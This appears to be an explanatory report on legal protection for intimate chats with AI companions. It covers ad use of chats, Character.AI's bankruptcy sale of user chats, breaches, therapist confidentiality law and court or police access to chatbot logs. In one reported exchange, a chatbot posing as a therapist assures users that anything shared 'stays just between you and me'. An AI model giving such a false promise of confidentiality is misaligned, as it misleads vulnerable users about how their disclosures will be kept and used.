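Meta AI is the assistant built into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta can use people's conversations with it to personalise content and ads across its services, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (August 2026). This includes some interactions through Meta's smart glasses. Meta says it does not use conversations on some sensitive subjects, such as religion, politics and health, to choose ads.

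Meta's exclusion stops conversations on certain topics from influencing ads, whereas OpenAI's stops ads from appearing in such conversations. If both companies follow their rules, a conversation about lithium should not affect the ads a person sees on Instagram, but it could in principle affect a later ad in ChatGPT. But OpenAI's list includes grief and loneliness, which are not among the topics Axios reports from Meta's. To protect companion users well, a rule would need to apply Meta's kind of restriction to OpenAI's longer list.

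Anthropic promotes Claude as ad-free. It argues that even ads displayed separately from Claude's answers would undermine a space meant for thinking, though it says it would explain its reasons if it changed its mind. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that there were "no plans whatsoever" for ads in Gemini, because people need to trust that an assistant's recommendations are unbiased. But the trade magazine Adweek had reported a month earlier that Google was telling advertisers to expect them in 2026, and by August Axios was describing Google as exploring ways to advertise on its chatbot. Musk said in August 2025 that he planned to let companies pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. Altman changed his mind about ads in less than two years, so a company's current lack of ads is weak evidence of what it will do with memories it keeps for longer.

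### What private modes offer

A user can avoid many of these uses by choosing a private or temporary mode. ChatGPT's temporary chats stay out of memory and training and carry no ads. Grok's private chats also stay out of training, and xAI deletes them within about 30 days unless it has a legal or safety reason to keep them. But Christakis points out that these modes rarely limit which employees can read a chat while a copy exists.

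Meta has begun to introduce a stronger version, called Incognito Chat, in which its servers process a message only to answer it and store nothing. Axios compares this to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which is designed so that even Apple cannot read users' requests. If these systems work as described, users no longer have to trust a policy about what employees may do. But the systems also limit how much history is available for personalisation, so a person who wants a companion to remember her must generally use the ordinary mode and accept its rules.

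## What happens to intimate chats when a provider is sold or breached?

The settings and promises that protect a user's chats come from a company that can fail. Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 allows a company to deal with its debts under court supervision and sell its assets. Character.AI's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) cited legal, regulatory and operational difficulties and warned that the platform would close if nobody made a workable bid. At least seven families had sued over suicides or mental health harms that they attribute to its chatbots, according to Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026), published by the news site The Record.

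Character.AI users talk with characters that they or other users have created, some of which pose as therapists or doctors. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* notes that the company stores every exchange on its servers. The assets offered for sale included the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The company links each chat to the user's profile and to metadata such as an IP address. It also gave some users risk scores, a form of safety flag. A buyer could therefore receive a user's risk score along with the user's chats.

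### When a bankrupt company may sell personal data

Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell its assets with the court's approval. In 2005 Congress added a restriction on personal data, in section 363(b)(1), which works in three steps:

1. The court looks at the privacy policy in effect on the day the company filed. If that policy did not prohibit transferring customers' identifying information to outsiders, the restriction does not apply.
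2. If the policy did prohibit transfers, the company may still sell the data where the particular sale is consistent with the policy, for instance because the policy makes an exception for a sale of the whole business.
3. Otherwise the sale needs a consumer privacy ombudsman and the judge's approval. The judge must consider the circumstances and conditions of the sale, and must find that nobody has shown that it would break other laws.

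Under section 332, the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, appoints an independent ombudsman at least seven days before the hearing. The ombudsman can tell the court what the privacy policy allows, what customers stand to lose or gain, and which alternatives would do less harm. The judge can still approve a sale against the ombudsman's advice.

These rules make the wording of a privacy policy unusually important. A company must go through the third step if it promised never to hand over its customers' data, but may avoid it if its policy is loose or it has none. The pressure to sell is strong because data may be among the few valuable assets a failed company has left. Gotberg (2025), in testimony to the US Senate's judiciary committee, pointed out that selling data in breach of a policy repays creditors by harming customers, although the law ranks the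 two groups' claims equally.

The restriction also covers only "personally identifiable information", which the Code defines as names, addresses and similar details, plus other information that would identify the person. A chat log attached to an email address probably qualifies, but one without account details might not. The contents of such a log can still identify the writer, as Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley.

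### The 23andMe sale

The closest precedent is the sale of 23andMe, a DNA-testing company with about 13 million customers that went bankrupt in March 2025. The company first argued that it did not need an ombudsman, and *Data for Sale*, an analysis by the law firm White and Williams, concluded that this argument had a legal basis. 23andMe proposed a "customer data representative" with less oversight instead, according to Mondaq's *23andMe Bankruptcy Update*. The parties eventually agreed to an ombudsman, the law professor Neil Richards.

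Richards thought that a company's "policy" should include everything it had told customers about privacy, even on its blog, and that each customer might be covered by the version in force when she signed up. In *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri disagreed. The judge counted only the formal policy in effect on the day the company filed for bankruptcy, which had allowed for a sale of the business since 2007. He acknowledged that a company could loosen its policy just before filing to avoid an ombudsman, but noted that a court could appoint one anyway.

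23andMe also argued that a permissive policy freed it from state privacy laws. The judge rejected this, because a bankrupt company must generally obey the same limits on what it can sell as any other seller. So Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center went too far when she called bankruptcy a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge" (quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*). The ruling does not bind the court in Delaware, but one of the precedents behind it comes from the federal appeals court whose decisions bind that court.

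State law gave 23andMe's customers little control over the sale. California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah each require a DNA-testing company to get a customer's separate consent before it transfers her data. 23andMe planned to move the data to a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary. The judge held that a company's own subsidiary did not count as an outsider under these laws, so neither step required consent.

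Richards had recommended asking every customer for permission. The judge declined to order this because he expected the company to restructure the deal to avoid formally transferring the data. That would have cost about $20 million and left customers with fewer protections. Customers could delete their accounts instead, and about 1.9 million had done so by the time of the hearing in June 2025. But the judge acknowledged that this option didn't help people who had lost their login details, ignored the company's emails or died.

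### The dispute over Character.AI's chats

On 27 October 2026, the US Trustee objected to Character.AI's plans. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) quotes the filing. The company "may disclose certain information" in connection with a sale of its assets, according to its policy. The Trustee called this ambiguous because disclosing data is not clearly the same as selling it. The company had updated the policy on 1 July, apparently while it was looking for a buyer. The Trustee wanted to know what earlier versions had allowed and how the company had told users about the changes. Character.AI replied that its policy permitted the sale and that the law did not require an ombudsman, though it would accept one "under appropriate circumstances".

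If the Delaware court follows the 23andMe ruling, the July policy applies, which helps the company. But its wording is weaker than that of 23andMe's policy, which said data could be "accessed, sold or transferred" in a bankruptcy. The states also point to a line in Character.AI's policy, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". However, older versions of 23andMe's policy also combined an assurance about not selling data with an exception for a sale of the business, and the judge thought even those would have allowed the deal.

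The chatbots also assured users of confidentiality. When consumer groups asked a character posing as a therapist about confidentiality, it answered, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) cites a court notice from the states as the source of this exchange. A chatbot's output is not company policy, and the 23andMe judge disregarded even what the company had written outside its formal policy. State laws against deceiving consumers might give the chatbot's answer more weight.

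On 30 October the judge encouraged Character.AI to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). He later ordered the appointment, and the Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert. Her task is to review any proposed sale of accounts, chats, sensitive personal information or AI-related assets, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), a press release from Oregon's justice department.

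Character.AI had published a draft sale contract that left out all nine conditions the states had set, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. On 16 November, the company signed a $10 million deal with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, Character.AI's promises to the buyer about user consent and age checks lapsed once the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for the period afterwards. The deal also depended on a court order that would let the chats move without further consent and protect the buyer from claims over past conversations.

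The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, was three days old when it signed. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that Character.AI asked the court to keep the buyer's financial backer secret. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Once this was known, the Trustee and the ombudsman withdrew their objections to Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella). They had objected to its status in the auction, so withdrawing the objections does not mean they approved the transfer of the chats.

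The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia filed their own objection in late November. They argued that the buyer could ignore requests to delete data, use the chats however it liked and resell them. They also argued that state law bars the sale of sensitive chats and of chats that people wrote as minors, and that federal law requires companies to get a parent's permission before sharing data about a child under 13. Some of their arguments rely on new state laws on companion chatbots. The court had not ruled on any of these claims by 6 December.

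The November contract supports the states' claim that the deal itself placed no privacy limits on the buyer. However, privacy and consumer protection laws would still apply to the buyer. Saubestre thinks the existing policy would also bind a buyer until users agreed to a change, although she expects some would agree in return for an incentive.

### The auction result

Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai auction with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that $24.7 million of this was cash. That is about $1.20 for each US account, and it also pays for the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney won a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property for $20 million, in a deal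 that did not appear to include personal data, according to the Trustee.

Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says chats will move with the platform so that users can keep their accounts, characters and histories. Many users would probably want this, since someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year would lose that character if the platform closed. A rule that always required erasing chats in a bankruptcy would take away users' choice to keep them.

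The company also says that it will not transfer the accounts of under-18s, or data associated with them, to the buyer. This would meet one of the states' main objections if the final contract and the court's order include it. But a user who described her self-harm at 15 and is now 19 presumably has an adult account, as does a child who gave a false age. The states' wording covers chats that people wrote as minors, so it would protect the 19-year-old.

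Leaving chats out of the sale would not change models already trained on them, and Character.AI acknowledges in its documentation that it trains on users' interactions. The states also asked the court to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data. Jones cites a 2022 case in which the Federal Trade Commission required WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy models built with children's data. The public does not know which chats went into which Character.AI model, though the company told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of the sources of its training data.

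| | 23andMe (2025) | Character.AI (as of 6 December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | A non-profit run by 23andMe's co-founder | A new company backed by an investment firm |
| Price | $305 million | Over $32 million, plus $20 million from Disney |
| Privacy terms after the sale | Existing policy continues; permanent right to delete; no sharing with insurers | None in the November contract; the company says the buyer will maintain its standards |
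| Data left out | None, unless customers deleted it | Under-18 accounts, according to the company |
| Court's decision | Approved | Hearing set for 7 and 8 December |

The company expects to close both sales around 31 December if the court approves them. In the 23andMe case, the buyer agreed to specific protections before the judge ruled, and the judge cited them as one reason for approving the sale. He also observed that no court can ensure that data stays safe after a sale closes.

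### Breaches and the cost of keeping chats

In a breach, strangers can get the same data without any hearing or ombudsman. A breach can also help cause a sale. In 2023 hackers obtained personal data on about 7 million 23andMe customers, and the resulting legal claims were perhaps the largest strain on the company's finances. The victims became its main creditors, so the company had to sell its customers' DNA data partly to compensate people for the breach.

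In 2024 a hacker exploited security flaws in Muah.AI, a site offering AI girlfriends, and took data that included 1.9 million email addresses and users' prompts, many of them sexual. 404 Media reported the breach that October. In January 2026 Wired reported that two security researchers had found a flaw in the web portal of Bondu, which makes AI soft toys for children. Anyone with a Google account could log in and read more than 50,000 chat transcripts, essentially every conversation the toys had had except those that parents or staff had deleted by hand. Bondu fixed the flaw quickly and said it found no evidence that anyone other than the researchers had got in.

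Longer retention makes a breach worse because there is more to steal. Character.AI's active users spend an average of about two hours a day on the app, according to the Trustee's filing. At that rate, a single theft of the chat logs would expose about 60 hours of one user's conversations under a 30-day retention limit, or about 730 hours if the company kept a year's worth.

Longer retention also gives each chat more time to be caught in a breach. If the chance of a serious breach is $p$ a year and a provider keeps a chat for $t$ years, the chance that the chat is exposed is

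$$1 - (1-p)^t$$

If a stored chat has a 3% chance of being exposed each year, an invented but plausible figure, then a chat kept for a month has about a 0.25% chance of exposure, and one kept for five years has about a 14% chance. A retention limit helps less against an intruder who goes unnoticed for months, because he can copy new chats as people write them.

Some of the people at risk may have forgotten they have an account. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states' figure of 21 million appears to come from company records of US accounts created, which Kentucky cited in a lawsuit. The Trustee put the app's monthly active users at about 12 million worldwide. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that millions of the accounts were idle. In the 23andMe case, Richards suggested deleting the accounts of customers who had not logged in for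 years and did not answer emails. If Character.AI had done this before it went bankrupt, it would have had far fewer people's chats to sell or lose.

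## How does the law protect what people tell a therapist?

Much of the dispute over Character.AI's chats concerned a privacy policy that the company had updated about three months before it filed for bankruptcy. If someone in the United States tells a psychotherapist the same things, three legal protections normally apply, and a clinic cannot remove any of them by rewriting its privacy policy. People often confuse the three because they call them all "confidentiality".

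Under the duty of confidentiality, a professional must not tell anyone what a patient has told her, including the patient's employer and her own friends. Privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a person keep certain confidential communications out of legal proceedings. The Privacy Rule, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), limits how health insurers, most healthcare providers and their contractors may use and disclose patients' information.

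| | Duty of confidentiality | Privilege | HIPAA Privacy Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | State law and professional codes | Court decisions and state statutes | Federal regulation |
| What it restricts | The therapist telling anyone | Courts compelling disclosure | Use and disclosure of health information |
| What happens after a breach | The patient can sue or complain to the licensing board | The judge can exclude the evidence | HHS can fine the provider, but the patient cannot sue under HIPAA |

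Suppose a husband in a custody dispute wants his wife's therapy records. If the therapist just sends them to him, she breaches her duty of confidentiality and violates HIPAA. But HIPAA allows her to comply if he gets a court order, according to *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree…* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Her duty of confidentiality normally gives way to the order too. Only privilege lets the wife argue that, because the records came from therapy, the court should not have them. A therapist who takes only cash and never bills insurers electronically may fall outside HIPAA, but she still owes her patients confidentiality, and they can still claim privilege.

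### Jaffee v. Redmond

On 27 June 1991 Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Hoffman Estates, Illinois, answered a call about a fight and shot and killed a man named Ricky Allen. She said he had been about to stab someone, while his relatives testified that he was unarmed. Redmond then had about 50 counselling sessions with Karen Beyer, a licensed clinical social worker. When Allen's family sued, they asked for Beyer's notes to use in cross-examining Redmond. The trial judge ordered both women to disclose the notes' contents, and they refused. He told the jurors they could presume that the notes would have hurt Redmond's case, and the jury awarded the family $545,000.

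In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that federal courts cannot compel the disclosure of confidential communications between a licensed psychotherapist and a patient in the course of diagnosis or treatment. The Court concluded that the benefits of this privilege justify the loss of evidence. A physician can often treat a broken arm without knowing the patient's secrets, but a psychotherapist relies on the patient talking frankly, which the mere possibility of disclosure may prevent. The Court also thought that little evidence would be lost, because many patients would never say the things the other side hoped to find if they knew their words could be used against them. All 50 states already had some form of the privilege, so without a federal privilege, a patient whose state promised secrecy could have lost it by ending up in federal court.

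The appeals court had also sided with Redmond, but it wanted judges to weigh the patient's privacy against the need for evidence in each case. In her case the need was small because there were many eyewitnesses. The Supreme Court rejected this balancing test. A patient has to decide what to say during the session, perhaps years before a judge applies the test. If she cannot predict the result, the Court reasoned, she will hold back much as she would without a privilege.

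Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that the majority had ignored the "occasional injustice" the privilege would cause. Someone with a valid claim or defence might lose because the best evidence was in a therapist's file. He also doubted that patients needed the privilege, since psychotherapy had thrived before it existed. For most of history, he argued, people had taken their troubles to parents, friends and bartenders, none of whom could refuse to testify. Chief Justice William Rehnquist joined the part of the dissent that opposed covering social workers, whose training Scalia considered less rigorous.

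Neither side had much evidence on the central question of how many patients would stay silent without a privilege. The majority cited studies collected in briefs from professional associations, and Scalia pointed out that 14 outside briefs supported Redmond while none supported Allen's family. His doubt that patients would stay silent has some force for AI companions, because millions of people already confide in them without any privilege. But many of those people misunderstand what the company keeps, so their openness does not show that they would accept disclosure in court.

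### When the privilege gives way

A patient can give up the privilege, even by accident. According to *Psychotherapist-Patient Privilege*, a chapter of a treatise on evidence, she waives it if she voluntarily discloses a privileged communication to someone else, testifies about it, or fails to object when her therapist testifies.

A patient also usually loses the privilege if she puts her own mental state at issue. If she claims that a car crash caused her depression, for instance, the defendant will want to know whether she was already depressed. Federal courts disagree about when the exception applies. Some lift the privilege for any emotional distress claim, while others do so only if she relies on what she told her therapist. A user who sued the provider of an AI companion for psychological harm would also put her mental state at issue, so a privilege modelled on therapy might not protect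 her chats in that lawsuit.

States have added many other exceptions. In his dissent, Scalia listed those that applied to social workers in 1996. Illinois and Wisconsin lifted the privilege for information about a homicide, Texas lifted it in criminal prosecutions, and most states with such a privilege lifted it for child abuse. Others made exceptions for proceedings to commit a patient to a hospital and for court-ordered examinations. The majority thought these differences too small to undermine the states' agreement on the basic principle.

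The Supreme Court left the details of the federal privilege to later cases. *Too Early to Judge Impact Of Precedent-Setting Ruling*, in Psychiatric News, reported that one unsettled question was whether the privilege covers prescriptions. The law professor Melissa Nelson argued that talk therapy needs confidentiality but that drugs work without it. On that view, what a patient tells her psychiatrist about her marriage has a stronger claim to protection than her lithium prescription.

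### What counts as psychotherapy notes

HHS's *Does HIPAA provide extra protections for mental health information* explains that HIPAA's Privacy Rule generally treats a psychiatric diagnosis like any other health information. The main exception is for psychotherapy notes, partly because they are especially sensitive and partly because usually only the therapist who wrote them needs them.

The definition in the eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions* has five elements:

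1. They are notes in any medium, so a paper notebook and a computer file both qualify.
2. A healthcare provider who is a mental health professional recorded them. A family doctor's notes about a patient's marriage would not normally qualify.
3. They document or analyse the contents of a conversation. This covers the therapist's own speculation as well as the patient's words.
4. The conversation took place in a counselling session, whether private, group, joint or family.
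5. They are separate from the rest of the patient's medical record. If the therapist types the same paragraph into the main record, it loses the extra protection.

The definition excludes several kinds of information even if they are kept in the separate file: prescriptions and medication monitoring, session start and stop times, the type and frequency of treatment, clinical test results, and any summary of the patient's diagnosis, functioning, treatment plan, symptoms, prognosis or progress.

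This leaves little. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder tells her psychiatrist that she stopped taking her lithium three weeks ago because it made her feel dull and her husband had started calling her cold. She also describes a night when she thought about suicide. *Are the Notes "Psychotherapy Notes" Under HIPAA?* (2024), a flowchart from the law firm Lathrop GPM, turns the definition into questions that a clinic can ask about each item.

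| What the psychiatrist writes | Ordinary record or psychotherapy notes? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Session ran from 4.00 to 4.45 | Ordinary record | Start and stop times |
| Weekly cognitive behavioural therapy | Ordinary record | Type and frequency of treatment |
| Stopped lithium three weeks ago; restart at a lower dose | Ordinary record | Medication and its monitoring |
| Score of 17 on a depression questionnaire | Ordinary record | Result of a clinical test |
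| Bipolar disorder; sleeping four hours; recent suicidal thoughts | Ordinary record | Summary of diagnosis and symptoms |
| What she said about that night, and about her husband calling her cold | Notes, if kept separately | Contents of the conversation |
| "Afraid of becoming her mother?" | Notes, if kept separately | Analysis of the conversation |
| The same question typed into the main record | Ordinary record | Not separate |

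A psychiatrist can send a patient's ordinary record to another doctor for treatment, or to an insurer for payment, without the patient's signature. The insurer can therefore learn that a patient stopped taking lithium, but not what her husband said, which is recorded in separate psychotherapy notes. The American Psychiatric Association notes that insurers cannot review psychotherapy notes in an audit, and that Medicare may not deny a claim because a therapist did not provide them.

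### What the authorisation has to contain

In most cases a clinic needs the patient's signed authorisation before it uses or discloses psychotherapy notes. HHS's *Does the HIPAA Privacy Rule permit a covered entity to disclose psychotherapy* states that this applies even when the recipient is another provider treating the patient.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization is required* (2020) requires an authorization form to describe the information, name who may disclose and receive it, state each purpose, and give an expiry date or event. The form must also be in plain language and warn the patient that the recipient might pass the information on without HIPAA's protection. She can revoke the authorization in writing at any time, though this does not undo what the clinic has already done in reliance on it.

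Two further conditions make it harder for a clinic to get a patient's signature without meaningful consent. The clinic can combine the form only with another authorisation for psychotherapy notes, so it cannot include the request in general paperwork. It also generally cannot refuse to treat a patient because she won't sign, except when the treatment is part of a research study.

A clinic can use or disclose the notes without an authorisation in these cases:

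- The therapist who wrote them uses them to treat the patient.
- The clinic uses them in its own programmes for training mental health students and practitioners under supervision.
- The clinic defends itself against a legal action that the patient has brought.
- HHS investigates whether the clinic complies with HIPAA, or a health oversight agency examines the therapist.
- Another law requires the disclosure.
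- A coroner or medical examiner needs them.
- The disclosure is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to someone's health or safety.

These exceptions are narrower than those for the rest of the patient's record. A lawyer can obtain ordinary records with a subpoena that no judge has approved, if the lawyer tries to notify the patient or seeks an order limiting the records' use. The exceptions for psychotherapy notes do not allow this, although a court can still order their disclosure unless privilege applies.

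The Code of Federal Regulations' *Access of individuals to protected health information* (2020) gives patients the right under HIPAA to inspect and copy most of their health records, but not psychotherapy notes. The law firm Foley points out that parents, who can often obtain a child's medical records, also have no right to a copy of these notes. The exclusion lets a therapist write down a tentative or unflattering idea without worrying that the patient will read it, but the patient may never discover a mistake in the notes.

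### Tarasoff and the duty to protect others

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, then released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then told staff to destroy the therapy notes and the letter to the police, and to take no further steps to commit Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

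Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued after a therapy patient killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the circumstances, this could mean warning the intended victim, notifying the police or taking other steps. In an earlier ruling in the same case, the court had referred only to a duty to warn.

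The *Tarasoff* majority accepted that confidentiality matters in therapy but thought it should yield when someone else's life is in danger. Justice William Clark dissented, arguing that dangerous patients would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts, which could lead to more violence. Others doubted that therapists could predict violence well enough to justify a duty to protect potential victims. Clark's objection resembles the reasoning the U.S. Supreme Court later adopted in *Jaffee*, since both assume that people say less when they expect a listener to repeat it.

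A therapist's duty to protect people whom a patient might harm varies by state. California narrowed the duty by statute to cases in which a patient communicates a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist there can satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Texas allows therapists to alert medical staff or the police, but its supreme court declined in 1999 to create a duty to warn victims. In 2016 Washington's supreme court held that the duty could extend to foreseeable victims the patient had never named.

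HIPAA imposes no duty to warn, but it permits a provider to disclose information in good faith to someone reasonably able to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat, including a threat to the patient herself. If state law requires a warning, HIPAA's exception for disclosures required by law also applies. HHS proposed in 2021 to replace "serious and imminent" with "serious and reasonably foreseeable", according to Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*. The change would let providers act earlier but on weaker evidence. According to Gayed (2026), in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*, the final rule based on that proposal takes effect on 19 January 2027. Providers will need to check which standard it contains.

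The law treats past crimes differently from future threats. According to the eCFR, HIPAA sometimes lets a provider help the police identify someone who has admitted to taking part in a violent crime, but not if the provider learned of it in therapy. In *Jaffee* the Supreme Court suggested that a patient's privilege to keep a therapist from testifying must give way if only a disclosure by the therapist can avert serious harm. Some federal courts have since recognised an exception for dangerous patients, while others have held that a therapist can warn a victim without the patient losing the privilege at a later trial.

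### Why HIPAA does not cover most companions

Whether HIPAA applies depends on who holds the information, not on how sensitive it is. The law covers health plans, clearinghouses that process health data for billing, and healthcare providers who use electronic transactions such as insurance claims. It also covers contractors ("business associates") that handle patients' information for them. Replika sells a companion directly to consumers and normally falls into none of these categories. HIPAA therefore protects the sentence "I stopped taking my lithium" in a psychiatrist's file but not in Replika's chat log. Other laws, including consumer protection law, still apply to the log.

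HIPAA can cover a companion if, for instance, a hospital provides it to patients and signs a contract with the company that runs it. If a patient downloads her psychiatric record and uploads it to an ordinary chatbot, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but generally not the chatbot's. Such uploads may soon become more common. The November 2026 rule requires providers to answer requests for records within 15 days and makes transfers to personal health apps free, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026).

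### What a rule for companions could copy

Lawmakers could adapt the requirement for separate storage to AI companions. A therapist can lock her notes away because nobody else usually needs them, but a companion has to read its chat log or saved memories to remember the user. A rule could let the companion read these records to answer the user, much as a therapist consults her own notes, while keeping them from the provider's advertising and training systems. This seems technically feasible, since OpenAI says it already stores its safety summaries apart from ChatGPT's general memory.

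However, HIPAA's definition of psychotherapy notes would be a poor model. It excludes medication and summaries of diagnoses and symptoms, which are among the most sensitive contents of a saved memory. Under a rule that copied it, the long transcript might have extra protection while the short entry "has bipolar disorder, stopped lithium" had none. The short entry is also easier to search and would be more useful to an advertiser.

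The authorisation requirement would change current practice more. A provider that wanted to train on intimate chats would have to ask separately, state the purpose and give an expiry date, instead of relying on the terms users accepted when they signed up. It also could not deny the service to people who refused. Google's February 2026 rules, which tied Gemini's memory to training outside Europe, would probably fail that test. The main risk is that people would get so many requests that they approved them without reading. Therapists rarely need to disclose their notes, so patients seldom see the form, but a companion's provider might want permission for many uses at once.

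The same requirement would also affect bankruptcies. HIPAA lets a clinic transfer ordinary records when it sells its business to another healthcare provider that HIPAA covers, because such a sale is part of a clinic's normal operations under the eCFR, but the exceptions for psychotherapy notes do not include a sale. If a similar rule had applied to Character.AI, the buyer would have needed each user's permission to receive their chats, much as Richards recommended in the 23andMe case. It would protect people who have forgotten their accounts, but some users who wanted to keep their companion might lose it because they missed an email.

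HIPAA's narrow exceptions could also serve as a model, particularly the distinction between preventing imminent harm and helping to solve a past crime. An AI companion provider could use a disclosure to respond to an emergency without gaining a general right to search its users' confessions. But HIPAA's training exception covers people learning to practise under supervision, and lawmakers should not extend it to training AI models.

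The role of the licensed professional would be much harder to reproduce. *Jaffee* protects communications with a licensed psychotherapist, and *Tarasoff* holds therapists to the standards of their profession. A Replika character, even one that calls itself a therapist, lacks a therapist's training and ethical obligations and has no licence to lose. This weakens the case for extending privilege to chatbots, a question that courts and legislators now face. It matters less for limits on selling disclosures or using them for advertising and model training. Scalia objected that privilege deprives courts of evidence, but a rule that stops a company from using someone's grief to select ads does not.

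When regulating AI companions, lawmakers should not copy the rule that lets therapists withhold their private notes from patients. The profile a companion derives about a user is the closest equivalent to those notes. A therapist may need privacy to think about a patient, but a company has a much weaker reason to hide what its software has concluded about a customer. If a companion has recorded a brother's psychiatric diagnosis as the user's own, the user needs to see the entry before she can correct it.

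## Can courts and police obtain what someone told a chatbot?

American courts and police can obtain chatbot conversations, often without contacting the provider. *Jaffee* protects what a patient tells a licensed psychotherapist, but someone who tells an AI companion the same things has to rely on general rules about searches and evidence. Which of those rules apply depends on who holds the chat and who wants to read it.

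| Route | Who supplies the chat | Usual standard | If the user has deleted the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of a phone or computer | The user, or police who seize the device | A warrant based on probable cause, or the user's consent | Copies saved elsewhere on the device may remain |
| Discovery request or subpoena to the user | The user | Relevant, proportionate to the case and not privileged | Deletion once a lawsuit is likely can bring penalties |
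| Discovery from a provider in its own lawsuit | The provider | The same, sometimes with names removed and limits on who may read it | A litigation hold can stop the erasure |
| Warrant to the provider | The provider | Probable cause and a specific description of what police want | A preservation request can stop the erasure |

Probable cause means a reasonable basis for thinking a search will turn up evidence of a crime. The main test in civil cases is relevance, which is much easier to meet.

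### Chats on the user's own phone

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally lets people refuse a search of their phone unless the police have a warrant. But most people consent, according to Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, who is quoted in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026). In September 2025 a Missouri student suspected of damaging 17 parked cars let the police look through his phone. They found that on the night of the damage he had asked ChatGPT whether there was "any way they could know it was me". He later pleaded guilty. Because he had consented, the police did not need anything from OpenAI.

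In a civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A teenager identified as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, claiming that their apps had damaged his mental health. The companies' lawyers put his ChatGPT conversations into the court record, including one in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about money and happiness. Because his claim put his own mental state at issue, a privilege modelled on the one for therapy would probably not have helped him.

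Deleting material during a lawsuit can make things worse for the person who deletes it. A tyre salesman in Michigan, whose former employer was suing him, asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. The employer found the conversation and argued that he had tampered with evidence. In August 2026 the judge ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal fees.

The *Washington Post* review behind these accounts found chatbot logs in 12 court cases over two years. That is probably a large undercount, since police and litigants don't have to present everything they obtain.

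### Warrants to the provider

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, governs how the government can compel companies to hand over customers' communications. Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it covers conversations with chatbots. Courts have long treated what people send to a website as an electronic communication, even though a computer receives it. On her reading, the government needs a warrant for the user's prompts and the model's replies. A Homeland Security agent cited the Act when he applied for a warrant to OpenAI in 2025, although Pfefferkorn concedes that he may have reused a template written for email warrants.

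The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reaches the same conclusion on Fourth Amendment grounds. OpenAI's policy is to release the content of chats to law enforcement only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. xAI's policy is looser and mentions a subpoena as one possible basis for disclosure.

A claim of privilege does not normally stop a warrant for chatbot conversations. In *United States v. Kim*, a federal judge in New York in June 2026 rejected a challenge to a warrant for a defendant's ChatGPT prompts, which the defence had argued were connected with his communications with his lawyers. Roth and Wexler explain in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (Stanford Law Review Online) that privilege can still limit what investigators read after they seize the material.

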